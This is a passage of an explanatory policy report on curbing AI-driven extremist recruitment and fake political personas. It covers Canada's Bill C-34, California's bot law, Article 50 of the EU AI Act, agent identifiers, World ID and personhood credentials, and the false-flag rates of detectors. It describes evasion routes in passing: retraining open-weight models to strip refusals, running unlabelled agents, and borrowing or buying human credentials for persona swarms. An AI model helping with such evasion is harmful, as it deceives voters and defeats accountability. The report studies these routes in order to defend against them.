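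No Canadian law yet settles when a chatbot company must report a user. Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and to set up crisis intervention protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence. Harmful content under the bill includes content that aims to recruit people to commit or facilitate violent extremism, so a recruiting chatbot could fall under the bill (House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026)). According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*, the bill would not force companies to search proactively for such content. A committee was still studying the bill on November 19 (CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026)).

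Critics fear that the bill would encourage companies to report too much. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies towards caution. The risk is real because a company could face a large penalty for failing to report a user who goes on to kill, but hardly any for reporting a harmless user, such as a novelist. Parliament could reduce this risk by defining the threshold for reporting and protecting companies that follow it in good faith.

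A separate bill would require electronic service providers to keep more metadata, such as records of who contacted whom and when, and would give police easier access to it. The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026) reports that more than 20 civil society groups oppose the bill. The bill might help police trace an agent to its operator, but they would still have to know which account to investigate. Police lacked that information at Tumbler Ridge, although OpenAI had it.

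### Models that nobody can switch off

None of these defences works against an open-weight model on a private computer, because there is no account to monitor or close. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids using them for terrorism, but Meta would have to learn who had broken the licence before it could enforce it. Users can also retrain a model to remove its refusals, as the seller of the Nazi chatbot apparently did.

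Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old and measures general ability, so the gap may have changed, and it could be larger for some kinds of work. Hackenburg and colleagues' results with a small Llama model suggest that a small gap hardly matters for persuasion, so the secretary would lose little by switching from OpenAI to a downloaded model.

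A developer's last chance to act is before release, when it could remove extremist texts from the training data. Nikolaev and Mattheis consider it an open question whether this is better than keeping the texts with proper context. Their sample contained no jihadist propaganda, and they suggest that this may be because online platforms remove material from banned groups. If that is right, bans such as Britain's may indirectly affect what models learn. But the sample was small, and a model can write a persuasive message to a lonely young man without having been trained on propaganda.

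### Who can still intervene

A downloaded model still needs a computer to run on and some way to reach people. Social networks can remove the posts and accounts, whichever model was used. One of their main tools against terrorist propaganda is a shared database that in early 2024 held 2.3 million hashes (digital fingerprints) of about 408,000 distinct items, as Kelley and colleagues report. Hash matching works well when people repost the same video, but much less well against AI-generated propaganda, because each new version has a different hash. Networks have to look for suspicious behaviour instead.

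Companies that host models can remove the ones built for abuse. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously racist message board, but people who already had a copy could keep using it. Cloud companies can close the account of someone who rents computers to run thousands of agents, if they find out what the agents are doing. They can't stop someone from running a small model on their own laptop.

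Payment firms can make it harder to sell an extremist chatbot or pay for a large operation, but this pressure has limits. In October 2018, after a user of the far-right network Gab murdered eleven people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh, PayPal, Gab's hosting company and its domain registrar all cut the network off. Gab was back online in about a week with the help of a more sympathetic registrar.

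## Can registration and identity checks tell AI agents from people?

A social network usually can't tell which model wrote a message, but it can ask for information about the account. It could require bots to be labeled, ask AI agents for an identifier that can be traced to someone responsible, or ask people to prove that they are human. Labels and identifiers work only if the operator cooperates, so an account without one could belong to a person or an undeclared bot. Proof of humanity avoids this problem by putting the burden on people instead.

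| Design | Who issues it | Who checks it | A dishonest operator's easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The operator or provider, by labelling the bot | Readers and platforms, then prosecutors or regulators | Leave the label off |
| Agent identifier | Usually the provider | The website or service that the agent contacts | Run a downloaded model without one |
| Personhood credential | A government, company or other body that has checked the person | The website where the person opens an account | Borrow or buy credentials from real people |

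### California's bot law

Since July 2019, California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* (Public.Law) has banned the deceptive use of bots online to influence a sale or a vote. The ban applies when an operator intends to mislead a Californian about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of its messages. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

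The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) expected the statute's intent requirement to make violations harder to prove. If the secretary's agent poses as a local mother but writes only true things about the candidate, the secretary could argue that he deceived nobody about the content. The statute also defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or substantially all, not the work of a person, so having a volunteer approve the messages might take the account outside the law.

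California's bot law sets no penalty of its own, and a deceived voter cannot sue under it. The state's attorney general can instead use its unfair competition law, which allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation, according to Perkins Coie. If a court counted every message separately, a thousand deceptive messages could bring fines of up to $2.5 million. But the unfair competition law covers business practices, so it fits companies better than small political groups. The bot law also exempts platforms, according to Mondaq, so they have no duty under it to look for unlabelled bots.

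There seems to have been no prominent enforcement case in the law's first seven years. Operators may be obeying it, but more likely few people know when a bot has deceived them. A bill to amend the law stalled in a state Senate committee in August 2025 (LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025)).

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required AI systems that deal directly with people to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The duty applies even if no one intends to deceive. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out that the amendment that postponed the Act's high-risk rules left this duty in force. Providers must build the disclosure into the system, and the secretary might count as a provider if he assembled his own agent.

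Article 50 also covers published material. CADE's *EU AI Act transparency obligations take effect on 2 August* lists duties to label deepfakes and some AI-generated content on matters of public interest. The duty for text does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so the secretary's unlabelled articles could be lawful if a volunteer reviewed them properly.

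Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm William Fry (2026). The European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) to help national authorities apply the rules consistently, less than two weeks before the duties began. The powers to impose fines are too new for a lack of well-known fines to mean much.

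The secretary's agent could still campaign with an honest label, and the earlier research on labels suggests that it would be almost as persuasive. Labels would do much more against the forty invented supporters, because forty accounts marked as AI are no evidence that forty people like the candidate. The secretary would therefore leave the labels off those accounts, and if he runs an open-weight model, he can delete any instruction to disclose that it is an AI.

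California's definition depends on who produces the posts, so a real name and photograph would not excuse a person who lets an agent post through his own account. Article 50 similarly applies to the system that communicates with people. But a reader who sees a neighbour's name has little reason to complain, and without a complaint an investigation is unlikely.

### How an agent identifier would work

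A label shows people that they are dealing with an AI system, but not whose it is. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes unique identifiers that would link an action to a particular agent and to its user and developer. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed design in *IDs for AI Systems*. They assign each identifier to an "instance", roughly one continuing session with an AI system, because the same model can behave very differently from one session to another.

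When the secretary starts the agent, the provider would create its identifier, with one part naming the system and another the instance. The provider would attach information such as a description of the system, a record of past incidents and links to any agents that this one had created. The agent would send all this with each request to the social network, which would check the provider's digital signature. If a resident complained, the network would give the identifier to the provider, who could find the secretary's account and switch off the agent. The resident would not need to learn the secretary's name, because Chan and colleagues would let providers show some details only to the authorities.

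The links between agents would be especially useful against an AI swarm. If the secretary's agent created forty others to play the supporters, each would carry a link to that agent, so the network could trace all forty back to it. But the secretary could break the link by copying the instructions into new sessions by hand. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a provider could look for similar instructions from the same user, though they think a search this invasive may be appropriate only when the stakes are high.

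Existing technology can prevent most forgery. Encryption stops an attacker from altering an identifier on its way to the network, and a digital signature stops him from inventing one in the provider's name. A genuine identifier could still be attached to the wrong agent unless the provider ties it cryptographically to what the agent writes. These measures don't ensure that the information attached to an identifier is accurate. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it. A signature also proves only who signed, so a dishonest company could vouch for its own agents.

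Identifiers can also be borrowed or stolen. Suppose a party member with a clean record registers an agent and lets the secretary use it. She might hesitate to do this, because any complaint would lead to her and the record of misuse would stay with the identifier. If she agreed anyway, the police could at least ask her who was using the agent. If somebody had stolen the identifier, the police would have the name of an innocent person. Chan and colleagues therefore warn investigators against treating an identifier as conclusive evidence.

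The largest gap is agents without identifiers. A user who runs an open-weight model has no provider to issue one. Chan and colleagues imagine a free automated service that would issue identifiers to these users, like the one that already issues security certificates to websites. This would help a hobbyist whose agent needs an identifier to book a train, but an extremist would not apply for one. A network could refuse every agent without an identifier, but only if it could already tell which accounts were agents.

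Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with identifiers rather than a universal requirement. They want services to stay open to agents without identifiers, perhaps with limits on how much those agents can do. They think identifiers are most justified where an agent moves large sums of money or contacts people, and recruiting and canvassing both involve contacting people.

### Identifiers already in use

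Companies have started to deploy simpler schemes, mainly for shopping and web browsing. Under Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare began to support in 2025, a company publishes a cryptographic key and its bots sign their requests to websites. A website can then verify which company a bot comes from. A social network could use this to learn that an agent ran on OpenAI's service, but not that it worked for the secretary.

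AgentKit, a set of developer tools, links an AI agent to a human. World, a company that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, launched a test version with the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase on March 17, 2026. A person who has proved to World that they are human can delegate that proof to an agent, which PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers* calls "human-backed". One person can back many agents, and a website can set a limit for all of them together, such as one free trial (Particle.news' *World Launches AgentKit With Coinbase and Cloudflare’s x402 for Human‑Verified AI Agents*). World's tools for banks, launched in October, also verify AI agents, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026).

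AgentKit links agents to the person behind them but keeps that person anonymous. A social network could use it to ban all of one person's agents at once, but a candidate those agents had libelled would not learn whom to sue. It also provides no information about agents whose operators never signed up. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) considered it too early to judge whether identity schemes for agents would be effective or practical at scale, and the schemes launched since then have not been tested in an election.

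### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential moves the check from the agent to the human. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, set two requirements. An issuer should give each person only one credential, and nobody should be able to trace how that person uses it, even if the issuer and the websites share their records. One way to build it has four steps:

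1. A person enrols with an issuer, which checks that they are real and have not enrolled before. It might use a passport, a fingerprint or iris scan, or people who vouch for them.
2. The person's phone creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The issuer adds the public key to a list, and the private key stays on the phone.
3. When the person joins a website, the phone proves that it holds a private key matching some public key on the list, without revealing which one. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
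4. The phone also computes a code that is unique to that person on that website.

The code in the fourth step can be written as

n = f(k, s)

where k is the private key, s is the name of the website and f is a calculation that nobody can practically reverse. The same person always gets the same code on the same site, so the site can count their accounts or keep them out after a ban. On another site the code is different, so the two sites cannot match them.

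Adler and colleagues want several issuers to exist, so that no single one can shut a person out. But a person could then obtain one credential from each. If a network accepts m issuers and allows a accounts per credential, one person can open

m × a

verified accounts. With five issuers and three accounts per credential, that comes to 15. The secretary would need 14 people to run 200 personas, and his group has three hundred members. The credential would therefore restrain a lone fraudster much more than a party with loyal supporters.

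The paper makes a strong case that such a system is technically possible, but it proposes the system without testing it. Some of its lead authors worked at OpenAI and Microsoft, which sell the AI systems that make the credentials seem necessary. The authors say they are not endorsing any particular system, including World's.

### The record of World ID

World ID, the largest system of this kind, had about six million sign-ups in July 2024. By April 2026 it had about 17.9 million, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Only about 1.1 million were in North America, so a typical town of 10,000 people there might have 20 or 30 users. A local forum that required World ID before a council election would exclude nearly all residents.

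World is best known for the Orb, a device that photographs a person's eyes and face. According to the company's account in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb turns the images into an iris code, checks that the person hasn't already enrolled, sends the encrypted images to their phone and deletes its own copies. But people can also verify with a government document or just a selfie, and each website decides which level to accept. Adler and colleagues warn that AI can increasingly fool selfie checks. A "verified human" badge could therefore mean very different things on different websites.

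People seem to have started trading World credentials before the official launch in July 2023. Gizmodo relayed a report that buyers in China were paying as little as $30 for iris data from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. The company replied that sellers were instead sending verified World IDs to someone else's app, and that it had detected several hundred cases (Biometric Update). At $30 each, credentials for 200 personas would cost $6,000, which a national campaign could easily afford. This is only a rough estimate, because the price is old and World has since changed its system.

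World used to offer people its own cryptocurrency to sign up, which probably encouraged this trade, since someone who scans their iris for money has a reason to sell the result too. Colombia's consumer and data protection authority also found that the payments could undermine people's freedom to refuse, and that the company had not explained clearly how it would use the data. Its final order closed World's iris operation there and required the company to delete the data (ENTER.CO's *SIC confirma el cierre de World Foundation en Colombia*). Kenya also made the company delete the data it had collected (Biometric Update's *World’s iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another*). World suspended operations in Spain in 2024 and again in 2026 (El HuffPost's *Worldcoin, el proyecto de Sam Altman que pagaba por escanear tu iris*, 2026).

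These decisions count against World's methods more than against personhood credentials in general. A government could issue credentials to all passport holders without scanning their irises or paying them.

### When a person hands the account to an agent

A personhood credential cannot stop someone from verifying an account and then handing it to an AI agent. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a site doesn't limit how often people can use a credential. People would verify many accounts and pass them to AI systems, much as some workers now solve the puzzles that keep bots out of websites for a fraction of a cent each.

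They propose limiting the damage an agent can do. An agent with one account can still spread a false story, but it cannot also pose as the strangers who share it and agree with it. If the network catches the agent, the secretary cannot simply open another account. This works well against invented supporters, but it does not address one-to-one recruitment, where an agent needs only one convincing account and a list of lonely people to write to.

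Issuers can also make credentials expire quickly or ask holders to prove again that the credentials are theirs. World says that websites can now confirm that the same verified human is present throughout an interaction (Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it*). That would suit a video call. On a social network, the secretary could look into his phone's camera whenever prompted and let the agent do the writing, and checks frequent enough to stop him would irritate other users.

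People can have honest reasons to lend a credential to an agent. A disabled user might want an assistant to post for her, and AgentKit is meant to let people delegate openly. A network could allow this if the account showed that an agent was writing for a real person. The network would still need a way to detect agents in order to enforce this rule against people who hide them.

### Why a good detector would mostly flag people

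Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has a million accounts and that AI agents run 1% of them. A detector catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 2% of the humans. It would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 agents, but also 19,800 of the 990,000 people. Only

9,500 / (9,500 + 19,800) ≈ 32%

of the flags would be right. As with the providers' classifiers, most flags would be wrong because the targets are so rare.

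If the network automatically excluded every flagged account from political debate, it would silence about two people for every agent and miss 500 agents. For 90% of flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one person in a thousand, roughly a twentieth of the rate in the example. The share of correct flags also depends on how common agents are. If agents ran 20% of the accounts, 92% of the same detector's flags would be correct. But Adler and colleagues point out that nobody has a standard way to measure how many accounts AI systems run, so a network may not know whether its agents are rare or common.

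Detection errors would probably affect some people more than others. A detector that looks for machine-written text may flag an immigrant who uses AI to correct her grammar, and one that looks for activity at unusual hours may flag a night nurse. Adler and colleagues describe a man who, after an illness, speaks through an AI copy of his own voice and cannot convince companies that he is human. But a text detector would miss an AI agent that only reposts what real people have written.

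A flag is therefore a good reason to check an account, but not to exclude it. Suppose the network asks each flagged user for a personhood credential, and that 90% of the people can show one, while operators have borrowed credentials for 20% of the agents. The network would clear 17,820 people and, by mistake, 1,900 agents. That would leave 7,600 agents and 1,980 people flagged, so about 79% of the remaining flags would be right, much higher than before the check. But those 1,980 people would include many who have no documents or do not trust the issuers. They would need another way to appeal, preferably to a human.

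When a network wrongly suspects an account, slowing it down or no longer recommending its posts does less harm than banning it a week before an election. Personhood credentials make bans more serious because the banned person cannot start again with a new account. This helps keep out people who break the rules, but it is very harsh on those banned by mistake.

### Dissidents, people without documents, and the power of issuers

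The main objection to identity checks is that people who fear punishment need to speak anonymously. American law gives anonymous speech some protection. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign literature, ruling for a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A law that required people to use their legal names when posting about politics online would face the same legal problem.

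Adler and colleagues reply that their credential reveals no name and that neither the issuer nor the websites can trace it. They think it could avert worse measures, since networks overrun by AI might otherwise require everyone's passport. This is a strong reply if the system works as designed. But a dissident cannot inspect the cryptography herself, and she may stay silent if she merely suspects that the police can trace her. Her browser and phone can still identify her. In Colombia, the company argued that its encrypted and divided iris codes were no longer personal data, but the authority disagreed because the system could still identify people. The ruling covered the scans, not people's browsing, but it shows why a company's assurance may not be enough.

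Adler and colleagues concede that a hostile government could also refuse credentials to its opponents or keep an issuer's equipment out of the country. They accept that readers may start to dismiss anyone without a credential, which would hurt people who had good reasons not to get one.

Many people could not easily get a personhood credential. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may lose theirs. Adler and colleagues suggest that issuers could use biometrics or personal vouching instead, and that websites could require the credential only for extra features. But vouching does not reliably show that somebody has not already enrolled through another group of friends. An optional credential may also become necessary in practice if a network promotes verified accounts and hides the rest. A citizen without a passport might then be able to vote but not to be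 heard in the debate beforehand. On the other hand, about 3.3 billion people lack a digital identity that they can use for online transactions, and a credential that is easy to get could open some services to them.

Issuers would gain a lot of power because they could decide who counts as a person online and issue credentials for people who do not exist. Adler and colleagues worry that an issuer might give out fraudulent credentials for its own purposes. They propose outside audits, published software and a governing body with many members, similar to the one that coordinates internet domain names.

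Audits may restrain a company, but they would do little to stop a government that wanted credentials for its own covert campaign. The Chinese operation that OpenAI discovered apparently used thousands of fake accounts, and a state that issued credentials could verify every one of them. Foreign networks could reject that state's credentials, but they would exclude its dissidents along with its operatives, unless the dissidents could get credentials from another issuer.
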